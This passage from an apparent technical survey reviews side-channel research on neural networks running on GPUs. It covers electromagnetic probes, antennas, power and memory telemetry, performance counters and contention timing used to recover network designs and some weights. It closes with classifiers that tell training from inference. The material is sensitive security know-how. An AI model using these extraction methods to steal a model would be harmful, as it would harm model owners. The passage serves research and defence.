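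In the three studies that used a probe above the chip, the device signalled that inference was about to start by changing the voltage on one of its pins. This signal, called a trigger, makes every recording begin at the same point. Chmielewski and Weissbart describe an attacker who cannot control how the program runs, yet they added the trigger to the program themselves. An outsider would have to find the start of the computation in a continuous signal. Kurian and colleagues partly did this with an instrument that recognises a characteristic pattern in the radiation, but they still used the pin as a rough guide.

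One inference on NVDLA takes about half a second, which was too long for the oscilloscope to store in full at two billion samples a second. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the same inference repeatedly, recorded a slightly later piece each time and joined the pieces. This method works only if the device repeats the same job on request.

Horváth and colleagues set the Jetson Nano's GPU to 76 megahertz, about a twelfth of its maximum speed. They assume that the attacker collects training data from a second, identical device, but they collected both training and test data from one device. Kurian and colleagues likewise recorded their candidate networks on the same board that ran the unknown network. Neither study tested whether a signature recorded on one chip would identify the same network on another. Horváth and colleagues also say their result applies only to the version of NVIDIA's software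 they used, because that software decides how each layer runs.

Each recording contains only one network, with no second job on the accelerator. Linux was running in the background on the Jetson Nano and beside NVDLA, and its interruptions shifted parts of the Jetson traces in time. Kurian and colleagues suggest running other operations alongside the network as a defence, since these would blur the layers' signals, but they did not measure how far accuracy would fall. On a machine shared by several users, such interference would be normal.

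## How well have probes identified networks on full-size GPUs?

The Jetson Nano's GPU has 128 cores, while the five desktop cards that Xiao and colleagues tested have between 3,072 and 5,888. A GPU splits each layer into threads, small streams of calculations that run side by side. Even on the Jetson Orin Nano, a newer embedded board, one convolutional layer ran as 512 threads for a single image and 7,232 for a batch of 16, according to *BarraCUDA*. A sensor outside the chip picks up the sum of everything running at once, so the signal no longer shows a separate run of multiplications for each neuron, as it did on a microcontroller.

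The operations still run one after another, so an observer can see when each one begins, how long it lasts and how heavily it loads the chip. Researchers have used this information to reconstruct whole networks, first from millimetres away and later from several metres. They recorded only inference. Maia and colleagues expect their method could also work on the forward passes of a training run, but they didn't test this.

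### From a power cable to a network design

Maia and colleagues' classifier takes in 128 samples (about 2.7 milliseconds of signal) at a time and gives each sample one of 12 labels, such as convolution, max pooling or ReLU. The labels can follow one another in any order, so the method doesn't need a list of known networks. A clean-up step merges neighbouring stretches with the same label and removes implausible ones, such as an activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it. Most of the remaining errors involve operations so short that the sensor, which takes 47,000 samples a second, barely registers them.

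A second set of networks estimates each layer's settings from the shape and duration of its signal. They also use the operation that follows, because its running time grows with the size of the layer's output. On 1,804 convolutional layers, the estimates were right 96 to 97 per cent of the time on average. That still leaves many errors in a deep network. If a layer has five independent settings and each estimate is right 96.5 per cent of the time, about one layer in six will have at least one wrong estimate.

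The last stage is an integer program, a calculation that searches for the best set of whole numbers that satisfies a list of conditions. It changes the estimates as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes, until they describe a network that could run. Each layer's output must match the next layer's input, kernel widths must be odd, and every convolution must obey

output size = ⌊(input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel width − 1) − 1) / stride + 1⌋,

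where the brackets mean rounding down and dilation is the spacing between the pixels that a kernel reads. Stride and dilation take few values in practice, so Maia and colleagues keep the first estimates of these two. The remaining problem is then easy to solve, even with more than a thousand unknowns.

A reconstructed network can have layers that fit together and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a layer takes an image 224 pixels wide and has a kernel width of 7, a padding of 3, a stride of 2 and a dilation of 1. Its output is 112 pixels wide. If the kernel width is wrongly estimated as 5 and everything else is right, the calculated output width is 113, which doesn't match the next layer's input. The smallest corrections are to reduce the padding to 2 or increase the next layer's input width to 113. Either can produce a working network, but the kernel width is still wrong.

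The method exactly recovered 40 of the 64 test networks on a Titan V, a high-end desktop card. The networks ranged from designs with fewer than ten layers to ResNet-101, and the largest had 514 operations. The test set was separate from the training set, but the same generator produced the random networks in both, and the training set also contained ResNet variants. The result therefore applies to new networks that are similar to those in the training set.

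In a smaller experiment, Maia and colleagues tested four digit-recognition networks from the internet that were not in the training data. They reconstructed each network's design from its signal, trained a copy with that design and used the copy to craft inputs that would fool the original. Between 80 and almost 100 per cent of these inputs worked, about as many as when the copy used the true design.

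Maia and colleagues trained the classifier on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another in a different computer, where it labelled 94.5 per cent of samples correctly. An attacker therefore doesn't need to train the classifier on the victim's own card. The studies of the Jetson Nano and the Edge TPU didn't include a test on a second copy of the hardware.

The magnetic signal shows which operations ran but not which earlier result each one used. Maia and colleagues assume that data passes through the network in a simple chain, and their method can't reconstruct designs with complicated branches.

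### Reading a GPU from another room

The magnetic field around a cable fades within centimetres, so a longer range requires a different signal. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used radiation from the clock that times a GPU's memory. This radiation carries several metres, and its strength rises and falls as the GPU reads and writes data. The team found it near 1,700 megahertz on an RTX 2080, a desktop card.

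The clock's frequency varies slightly by design, which spreads its energy over a wider band and helps the card meet limits on radio interference. This also hides the pattern of memory use in noise. Liang and colleagues recorded the variation, which repeats regularly, and reversed it in their measurements. They could then make out the layers of VGG16 and ResNet-18, two image-recognition networks, with the antenna two metres from the computer, including through a drywall partition 16 centimetres thick.

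Liang and colleagues identified the layers by eye. A convolution began with tall spikes, continued as an arc and ended with a gap, while a fully connected layer looked more even. Pooling and ReLU were too brief to recognise directly, but when one convolution took about half as long as the one before it, they inferred that a pooling layer between the two had shrunk the image. They describe the work as preliminary and give no accuracy figure.

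To find a convolutional layer's settings, Liang and colleagues compared its duration with a table of durations for 20 combinations of kernel width, stride and number of kernels. Some combinations were easy to tell apart. With a kernel width of 3 and a stride of 1, doubling the number of kernels from 32 to 64 increased the average duration from 14,192 to 27,479 samples. With a stride of 2, the same change increased it only from 9,658 to 10,047 samples. The standard deviations were 271 and 143 samples, so the two ranges overlap and a single recording may not be enough to tell 32 kernels from 64. They suggest combining several runs in such cases.

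Xiao and colleagues built ModelSpy, a system that reads such signals automatically, and presented it at a security conference in February 2026. Its antenna picks up signals at 5 gigahertz, just below the band that Wi-Fi uses. The memory clocks of the GPUs they tested run above 6 gigahertz, beyond the range of their radio, but rapid changes in memory traffic spread the signal widely enough to be detected at 5 gigahertz.

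Recording and labelling thousands of networks by antenna would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues trained the system mostly on memory reads and writes, which rise and fall much like the radiation. They recorded these with a profiler while running 2,300 networks on their own machines. The profiler also supplied the correct layer labels. They then trained the system further on antenna recordings of another 260 networks. Average accuracy was 97.6 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent when they trained on antenna recordings alone.

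### Where the 97.6 per cent applies

ModelSpy's 97.6 per cent accuracy is the share of time-steps it identified correctly, measured on 260 networks that were not in the training data. These networks included variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT, as well as random designs. The tests used five consumer GPUs, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The default distance was one metre, although the paper's abstract gives the accuracy alongside a working distance of up to six metres.

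Layer sequences were harder to recover for deeper networks. The normalised edit distance averaged 0.046 for AlexNet variants, 0.079 for VGG and 0.093 for BERT. It rose to 0.15 for ResNet-50 and to 0.20, or one correction for every five layers, for ResNet-101. Estimated layer settings were right 94.0 per cent of the time overall but only 78.3 per cent for LSTM layers, which process sequences through many very short operations.

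Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of distance with 100 networks on the RTX 3060 Ti. Accuracy per time-step was at least 86.7 per cent at five metres but fell to 42.3 per cent at seven. Accuracy for layer settings fell from about 88 per cent right beside the computer to 81.7 per cent at five metres. In a preliminary experiment, a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres.

ModelSpy scored 87 per cent at five metres, but the layer sequences it recovered may not be usable. Maia and colleagues' method had a similar score per time-step on Xiao and colleagues' recordings, yet its layer sequences needed roughly one correction for every two layers. ModelSpy's sequences could need fewer corrections, because its errors may be distributed differently.

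Walls reduced accuracy less than distance did. Accuracy per time-step was 97.1 per cent in the open and between 96.0 and 96.3 per cent behind wood, glass or concrete. A Wi-Fi access point using a channel close to the antenna's frequency reduced accuracy to 88.4 per cent when it was one metre from the computer, but had little effect at two metres.

ModelSpy can only recognise layer types and settings that appear in its training data. For example, it has difficulty with kernels of even width. Xiao and colleagues also publish recordings of larger language models, labelled "ChatGPT" and "Llama", and argue that their method could be extended to such models. They show that the signals have visible structure, but they do not reconstruct either model's design.

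### Batch size, software and other work on the GPU

| Study | GPUs | Sensor position | Possible answers | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V, GTX 1080 and several others | Millimetres from the power cable | 12 operation types in any order | About 64 to 96 for large images |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 m away | Layer types by eye; 20 combinations of convolution settings | 1 was enough for images of 96 × 96 pixels or more |
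| Xiao and colleagues | Five RTX 30- and 40-series cards | 1 m away by default, up to 7 m | Layer types from the training data in any order | 64 to 784 |

Small batches give weak, short signals. Liang and colleagues could get usable signals from single images of 96 by 96 pixels, but not from batches of three images of 28 by 28. Maia and colleagues needed far larger batches with their slow, cheap sensor, and they expect a faster one to work with smaller batches. Attackers can choose a suitable batch size only if they can send inputs, rather than just listen to the machine.

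The signal also depends on the software. In one 12-layer network that Xiao and colleagues recorded, the software used one convolution method for layers five to eight and another for the rest, and the two methods produced different signals. Maia and colleagues avoided such variation between recordings by using the same versions of the operating system, NVIDIA's software and the machine-learning library throughout.

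Xiao and colleagues tested how changing the machine-learning library affects accuracy. A system trained on networks running in PyTorch labelled 97.1 per cent of time-steps correctly in PyTorch but only 66.9 per cent in TensorFlow. Training on TensorFlow gave 82.8 per cent in PyTorch. Training on both libraries gave at least 95 per cent in each. An observer therefore needs training examples from the software in use, and may need new ones after an update.

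In most of these recordings, only one network was running on the GPU. Maia and colleagues also tested a GTX 1080 while unrelated work ran in the background. The target networks used between 10 and 45 per cent of the GPU. Light background work had little effect on accuracy, but once it used about 35 per cent of the GPU, its signal was as strong as the network's. At 45 to 50 per cent, the classifier labelled fewer than half of the samples correctly. Several of these papers propose deliberately running background work as a defence.

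A second GPU in the same computer is easier to deal with. Maia and colleagues could isolate one card's signal as long as its power cable was more than seven millimetres from the others.

### Weights at close range

Studies of full-size GPUs have so far recovered networks' designs but not their weights. But *BarraCUDA* (USENIX Security 2025) describes how to extract weights from the smaller GPUs of the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. Each GPU thread still adds up its products of weights and inputs one or a few at a time, so an attacker who knows the network's design and inputs can test guesses for each weight against the electromagnetic radiation, as on a microcontroller.

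The probe worked when placed beside capacitors in the board's power-supply circuit, so the supply does carry traces of individual values. Detecting them took at least five billion samples a second, about 100,000 times the rate of Maia and colleagues' sensor. The lower sampling rate may help explain why Maia and colleagues saw no effect from the values.

The attack recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and similar constants) from two layers of an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano, and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano. On the Jetson Nano, it took up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers. According to the paper, the attack should extend to desktop and data-centre GPUs, possibly with several probes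 to cover the larger chip, but the paper reports no test on one.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tensor cores, units in newer GPUs that multiply small tables of numbers in a single instruction and that large neural networks rely on heavily. At close range, the team extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network. They predicted the combined effect of all the threads that use the same weight, instead of one thread at a time, which reduced the recordings needed per weight from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer.

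This extraction also used a Jetson Orin Nano, not a full-size card. The team needed control over the inputs because a result in this layer depended on four weights at once. They set three of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result.

### A language model at 100 centimetres

The *Kraken* team also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They measured from 25 centimetres away in the open and from 100 centimetres away through glass. They tuned the antenna to the GPU's core clock, which they expected to carry more detail about individual values than the memory clock, although the core clock's radiation is much weaker.

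Each generated token was directly visible in the signal as a separate block of activity, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer. The first token took longer than the later ones, and larger batches made the signal longer, though not in proportion to their size.

The team then compared traces recorded while one weight stayed fixed with traces recorded while it took random values. They found a statistical difference after 300,000 traces, which shows that the weight affects the radiation but does not reveal its value. Each batch contained 32 or 128 copies of the same input, whereas a server with many users would normally process different inputs together.

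In the final experiment, Horvath and colleagues tried to identify the eighth weight in each of three tables, assuming they knew the first seven. They ranked 5,106 possible values by how well each matched 2 million traces recorded at 100 centimetres. The correct value came first in only one table, and fifth and twelfth in the other two. Random guessing would place it around the middle of the list on average, so the signal does contain information about the weights.

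Knowing the other seven weights made the task far easier. Without them, the attacker would have to test up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight and keep the rest of the calculation fixed while varying one input. That is difficult with a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that an outsider can't adjust individually. Horvath and colleagues conclude that stealing weights from a distance in this way is not yet practical.

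## What can be learned without a probe, from software readings and shared hardware?

A probe or antenna has to be placed close to the machine, but an observer with software access can use the machine's built-in readings, its performance counters or the slowdowns that other work causes on a shared GPU. Most of these signals are coarser than a probe's, and most studies have used them only to pick a network or its family from a list.

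### Readings that any program can request

In *Deep Neural Exposure*, Arefin and Serwadda (2021) tested how much a graphics card's own power readings reveal about the neural network it is running. They assumed an attacker who buys a program containing a network and can't read its code, but can run it on chosen images while recording the power. They used an RTX 2060 in a desktop computer and a monitoring tool that logged six readings, including the power drawn by the whole board, the chip and its memory. Ten well-known image-recognition networks each classified 100 images. The researchers trained a random forest on 70 per cent of the recordings and tested whether it could identify the network behind each of the others.

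With varied images, the forest classifier was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy was 73.6 per cent with pictures of cats and dogs. Arefin and Serwadda suspect that varied images make the networks behave in more varied ways, which gives the classifier better examples to learn from.

The test used only about 30 images per network. The team also ran the networks one after another, so each network's training and test recordings probably came from the same session. The classifier may therefore have learned features of the session, such as the card's temperature, as well as features of the network.

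Accuracy fell when the exact network was missing from the training data. Developers often adapt a well-known design, so Arefin and Serwadda trained a classifier on seven basic networks and tested it on 32 variants. It named the right family 42 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. This figure may overstate accuracy on unseen networks, because the list of variants includes some of the basic networks, such as VGG11 and ResNet-18. When all 32 variants were in the training data, a classifier named the exact one 64.2 per cent of the time.

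Memory use can be a better clue than power. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022), Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, recorded the total memory, processor and GPU use of a Jetson Nano, using a tool that NVIDIA supplies with the board and any user can run. They trained a random forest on 12 image-recognition networks from eight families, and it assigned new recordings of these networks to the right family 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy was at least 98 per cent for every combination of readings that included memory.

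A network's weights take up memory while it is loaded. Arefin and Serwadda list about 138 million parameters for VGG11 and 1.2 million for SqueezeNet, or roughly 550 and 5 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The Jetson's CPU and GPU share one memory, so a difference of this size shows up in the device's total memory use.

Patwari and colleagues' classifier also placed eight variants it was not trained on, with 87.2 per cent accuracy. Six of the eight had depths between those of related networks in the training data. For example, the classifier was trained on VGG11 and VGG19 and tested on VGG13 and VGG16. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well it would place designs that differ more from the training examples.

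Other programs on the device were a bigger problem. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent while an encryption program worked on 10 megabytes of data, but 16.9 per cent when it worked on 100 megabytes, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among eight families. The weights of ResNet-18 take up about 46 megabytes, so an unrelated change of 100 megabytes can easily hide them.

Knowing only a network's family helps an attacker. Patwari and colleagues altered images to fool a DenseNet that classified 83 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51 per cent when they assumed the wrong family and to 28 per cent when they assumed the right one.

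Many processors also keep a running total of the energy they have used, so a program can calculate average power by dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them. DeepTheft, built by Gao and colleagues, uses these readings to attack networks that run on the processor itself. It recovers the sequence of layers instead of choosing a network from a list, with a similarity score of 99.75 per cent, so built-in readings can reveal much more than which family a network belongs to. *Energon* (2025) uses a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

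### Counting what each kernel does

GPU performance counters have been used for this purpose since *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2018). According to Patwari and colleagues, Naghibijouybari's team ran a spy program on the same GPU as a neural network, read the counters through NVIDIA's profiling interface, and inferred the network's architecture from the counts.

*Leaky DNN* (2020) used the same interface against a network being trained on a shared cloud GPU. It exploited the delay when a GPU switches between programs. The layers followed each other too quickly for the attackers to tell them apart, so the attackers had to slow the training down by overloading the GPU. Anyone monitoring the victim's running time could have noticed the slowdown.

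A summary of the counts can be enough to identify a network. *InferNet* (2023) identifies a network's family and variant from the kernel names and the totals that an NVIDIA profiler prints after a run. It reports 100 per cent accuracy with complete profiles on its two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000. The kernel names help explain this result, because they often indicate which operation each kernel performs. An observer with access to the profiler therefore has a partial description of the program and less need to infer anything from physical effects.

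*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters for verification. Rahman and Tajdari say it reads 24 counters to tell families of inference work apart. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a different task, checking claims about the size of a language model, so it is unclear what the reported accuracy of 87 to 93 per cent refers to.

The size check targets fraud in which a customer pays for a large model and the provider answers with a cheaper, smaller one. Wave reads the counters while the GPU generates a token and searches for a model below the promised size that would produce the same readings. If it finds one, the provider may have broken the promise. Wave runs a similar search for models above a permitted maximum size.

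Generating each token during decode requires reading all of the model's weights, so the number of bytes read narrows down which models could have been running. At two bytes per weight, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes up about 34 megabytes, and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix takes up a quarter of that.

Xu and colleagues tested Wave on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen language models of various sizes, running on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. They checked whether it could detect a claimed model size that was 25 per cent below or above the true size. They also tested it against an operator who splits large multiplications into smaller ones to make a model look smaller. That test covered 14 cases, all with the same layer dimensions.

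Wave's repository includes instructions for measuring the profiler's overhead on each GPU, but its description gives no result to compare with Rahman and Tajdari's figure of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. A large slowdown is plausible, because a GPU can count only a few kinds of event at once and NVIDIA's profiler runs a kernel several times to count many kinds. This may be acceptable for a spot check, since the published test profiles only two generated tokens, and a token that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take about one second with 5,300 per cent overhead.

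Hardware counters can be read without slowing the model much. *ProfInfer* (2026), a profiler for language models on small devices, attaches to functions in the inference software and records hardware counters alongside them, adding less than 4 per cent to the running time. However, it is meant for engineers who want to speed up their own models, and nobody has tested whether its readings can identify an unknown one.

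### Slowdowns on a shared GPU

A program can learn about other work on the same GPU by timing its own operations, without requesting any readings about that work. In *TEXAS*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Motta (2026) used two small spy programs that an ordinary user can run. One repeatedly fetches data through the texture units, which are designed to read images for graphics. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory into the small memory beside its cores. Both time every operation. The operations take longer when another program uses the same parts of the chip, and the delays change with that program's activity.

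The spy programs would disturb each other if they ran together, so Motta ran them in turn and collected five million measurements from each. The program being spied on had to keep doing the same kind of work throughout both sessions. Motta cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 256 measurements and trained a neural network to classify pairs of windows, one from each spy program.

The 30 candidate workloads fell into five categories: 7 image-recognition networks, 13 transformers, 3 recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time), 2 diffusion-based image generators and 5 cryptocurrency mining programs. Motta recorded all 30 on an RTX 4070 and smaller selections on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070. The scores are F1, weighted by class size.

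| Question | Number of candidates | RTX 4070 | RTX 3050 | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of work | 5 on the RTX 4070, 4 on the others | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Family of transformer | 4 on the RTX 4070, 2 on the others | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| GRU or LSTM (recurrent networks) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet | 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Stable Diffusion or the smaller tiny-sd | 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
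| Model within the Gemma family | 5 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Model within a DeepSeek and Qwen group | 4 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Size of DenseNet | 3 | 0.63 | – | – |

Motta trained new classifiers for each GPU because the delays depend on the hardware. Motta describes the results as broadly consistent across the three cards, but the tasks were not equally hard. The RTX 5070 classifier had to distinguish only two transformer families, yet it scored lower than the RTX 4070 classifier, which had to distinguish four.

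Texture delays alone gave a score of about 0.93 on four categories, and copying delays alone gave about 0.70. Using both gave 0.94 on five categories. The thesis gives no combined score for the original four categories on the same card, so it is hard to tell how much the second spy program adds.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Motta trained the classifier on the first 80 per cent of each recording and validated it on the rest, so the training and validation data came from the same runs. Motta then kept the version of the classifier with the best validation score. Recordings from separate runs were set aside for a final test, but the scores given for the five categories and for the transformer families are validation scores.

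The method was unsuited to some workloads. The mining programs all keep the GPU's memory so busy that their delays look alike, and Motta did not try to tell them apart. In early experiments with 3D graphics, the delays changed so much from frame to frame that no stable pattern emerged.

Delays can also reveal how a language model is being used. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack that measures the delays caused when hardware moves blocks of data between memories. For Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, the traces showed when prefill ended and when decode finished. The researchers used these times to estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer. They tested 20 prompts, one at a time, and assumed that the attacker already knew which model was running. They also changed how the monitored programs reserve memory so that the programs would trigger these movements.

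These attacks reveal a model's type, structure or use, but not enough to copy it. Computer Architecture Today, a blog written by researchers in the field, concludes that no existing side channel can predictably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters.

### What vendors have restricted and what a customer can still read

NVIDIA's drivers have limited performance counters to administrators by default since 2019, the year after *Rendered Insecure* was published. Linux introduced a similar limit for processor energy counters in late 2020 in response to PLATYPUS, an attack by Lipp and colleagues that used power readings to extract secrets from other programs. Patwari and colleagues say that many systems no longer show ordinary users detailed statistics about each program, which is one reason their attack uses totals for the whole device.

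Such limits protect users of a shared machine from each other. They matter less when a customer has administrator rights on a rented machine. For example, the *InferNet* experiments included a profiler running on a GPU in Google's Colab cloud service.

Cloud providers can also use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to give each customer a separate share of a GPU's cores, memory and cache. Motta expects MIG to weaken or remove the delays that the spy programs measure, but did not test this. MIG is available only on expensive data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, and all three of Motta's cards are consumer models. Another NVIDIA service, Multi-Process Service, runs programs side by side without dividing the hardware, so spy programs can probably still measure the delays.

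Even under MIG, customers share a table that the GPU uses to look up memory addresses, according to work by Zhang and colleagues that Motta cites. Two cooperating programs on a commercial cloud used this table to exchange up to 31,000 bits a second across the MIG boundary. Such an exchange is easier than identifying the work of someone who isn't cooperating. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) also cites *Behind Bars*, a newer attack on the way MIG divides the cache.

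Several kinds of reading remain open. Rahman and Tajdari, who use them to detect training, list nine that are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, which dates from 2016:

- how busy the cores and the memory are (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the cores and the memory
- the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer

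A customer who rents a whole GPU sees only their own work in these readings. The readings reveal something about other people's work only when several users share the chip and the provider passes on totals for the whole chip. An operator who controls the machine's software might forge the readings.

Customers can also still measure time precisely. Any program on an NVIDIA GPU can read a counter of clock cycles. Intel processors have a setting that lets the operating system block the corresponding instruction, but Motta found no equivalent on NVIDIA GPUs. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that uses the counter defensively. It needs no special rights and measures how long each group of cores takes to reach each region of memory. The resulting map can help cloud customers check which physical chip they have rented. Blocking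 the counter would interfere with such uses and might not stop attacks, since Zhang and colleagues have also built a GPU cache attack that needs no timer.

### Why similar models are confused most

Networks in the same family usually repeat the same building blocks a different number of times. The blocks determine how a network uses arithmetic and memory from moment to moment, while the number of repeats mainly affects how long it runs and how much memory it needs. A short stretch of signal will therefore look almost the same for two sizes of DenseNet.

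Motta's windows are short, each containing 256 of the five million measurements, and can start anywhere in the network's run. Motta also scaled every window to the same average and spread, which removed differences in overall load that might have separated a large model from a small one. Horváth and colleagues recorded each inference from its start, so they could tell DenseNets apart by length.

A network's depth can still be estimated roughly from the delays. Motta trained a separate network to estimate the number of convolutional layers and tested it on DenseNet-121, which has 120 of them and was not in the training data. Average estimates ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images and on whether DenseNet-121 was in training or inference. The mean error was 28 layers, more than half the 48-layer difference between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, the next size up in Motta's set.

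Power readings produce similar confusion. When Arefin and Serwadda's classifier chose among 32 variants, it identified DenseNet-121 every time, but DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 only about a third of the time. It identified 42 per cent of the VGG13 recordings and all those of the large NASNet, an unusual design found by automated search. These percentages are rough because there were so few test images per variant.

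Networks from different families can also be hard to separate if they share components. Motta's most common mistake was confusing transformers with diffusion models, which contain the same kind of attention layers. On the RTX 5070, the F1 score was 0.70 for diffusion models and 0.93 for both transformers and image-recognition networks.

Training and inference on the same model also share the forward pass. Motta recorded nearly every network during both and found that the delays often looked different, but gave training and inference the same label and did not measure how reliably a classifier could tell them apart.

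## Can training be told from inference?

Two studies from 2026 built classifiers to tell training from inference, and both reported more than 96 per cent accuracy on their own recordings. Rahman and Tajdari used a GPU's built-in readings, taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe that took ten million samples a second.

### Telemetry from nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre GPU. The runs total about 117 hours of GPU time.

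| Type of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image classifiers and small language models; models of 7 to 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs; LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of others such as speech recognition |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle GPUs |

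The nine NVML signals in each 30-second window become 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, 13 per signal, such as the average, extremes and spread. Another 15 measure how closely GPU activity, power and memory use resemble their own values 1 to 20 seconds earlier, which detects slow repeating patterns. The rest include the growth of memory use, the share of time the GPU is idle and the ratio of power to activity.

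A random forest with 400 trees was the most accurate, at 98.21 per cent. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8 per cent. The gap suggests that combinations of features matter. For example, high power might indicate training only when memory use also follows a certain pattern.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two stages. The first forest uses all the features to separate machine learning from other work. The second separates training from inference without using the average and extreme values of power, memory use and clock speed. It therefore can't learn that a particular wattage on a particular GPU means training, and has to rely on how the signals vary over time.

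Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the result, which was 98.15 per cent. That window holds only five readings per signal, too few to show a rhythm of ten or twenty seconds, so the classifier doesn't need slow rhythms to be accurate.

### What the 98.2 per cent covers

Rahman and Tajdari calculated their figure of 98.21 per cent from 26,496 windows in 1,396 runs, which is every run except eight that were too short. At least 413 of those runs must have been disguised training, although they present the figure as a baseline for undisguised work. In the abstract, they describe it more accurately as covering the whole corpus.

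Most of the errors came from runs that were not disguised. The published error rates imply that false alarms outnumbered missed training windows by more than two to one. False alarms can only come from inference or other permitted work, and none of that work was disguised. The classifier missed little of the disguised training because its training data included other runs that used the same disguises. Its detection rate was much lower for some disguises that were not in its training data.

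The paper also reports two tests on undisguised work alone. In the first, a classifier trained on data from all nine GPU models classified every new run correctly. In the second, a whole type of workload was left out of the training data, and accuracy on that type averaged 97.6 per cent. The second test is harder, because in the first a new run could repeat a job that was already in the training data.

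A classifier that was right about all undisguised work would raise no false alarms, so the perfect score and the false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent must come from different classifiers or different tests. The false alarms may arise because a classifier that learns to recognise disguised training becomes more likely to mistake ordinary inference for training. Comparing false-positive rates with and without the disguised examples would settle this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

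### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single GPU but matched training and inference more closely. Their 17 language models had 4 to 21 billion weights. In most recordings, each model processed batches of the same size in training and inference, usually eight texts of 512 tokens, so a classifier couldn't use batch size to tell the two apart. Recordings of gradient accumulation, in which several batches contribute to one update, sometimes used smaller batches to fit in memory.

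The 25 non-AI programs were mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting, copying memory or calculating Fourier transforms. Some, such as 16-bit matrix multiplication, are also among the main operations in a language model. This overlap made the task of the classifier's first stage harder in one respect, but the list contained no complete applications, such as a physics simulation or a video renderer.

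Of the 30 features, 22 describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and eight describe the envelope, the strength of the current's fluctuations in successive two-millisecond frames. Fourteen of the 22 frequency features are the shares of power in separate bands between 20 hertz and 8 megahertz. One of the envelope features is how often the envelope drops from active to quiet.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their two-stage classifier on traces from models that were not in its training data. They divided the models into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with different groupings and averaged the results. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent, or about 32 wrong labels in 930 traces, and macro-F1 was 0.955.

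Kimpson later ran a similar analysis on the same published recordings and got lower scores, with an accuracy of 90.8 per cent (about 86 wrong labels instead of 32) and a macro-F1 of 0.891. He reduced the recordings to 200,000 samples a second and used 25 features instead of 30. The lower sampling rate alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Gargiulo and Kulp still reached 94.9 per cent at 153,000 samples a second. The choice of features and other details of the analysis therefore seem to change accuracy by several percentage points.

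His result still confirms that the recordings contain a real difference, because macro-F1 fell to 0.306 when he shuffled the labels to leave nothing to learn.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, while the optimizer update mostly waits for memory. Consider a model with 8 billion weights that trains on eight 512-token texts at a time, or 4,096 tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and the backward pass takes about four. At the H200's peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, the two passes together need at least 200 milliseconds. The update moves 128 gigabytes, which takes at least 27 milliseconds at full memory speed.

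A training trace therefore contains a quiet stretch of some tens of milliseconds in every step, which a loop of forward passes lacks. The coil doesn't record the steady current, so the quiet stretch appears as weaker fluctuations. The frequencies change too. Gargiulo and Kulp found that 1.47 per cent of the signal's power lay above 20 kilohertz during the update, compared with about 0.4 per cent during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz.

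They also defined a direct measure of the dip:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope / median of the envelope).

This measure uses the envelope, calculated in half-millisecond frames. If the envelope's median is 10 units and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 3, the depth is 0.7. The envelope is fairly even during forward and backward passes, so without an update the depth stays near zero.

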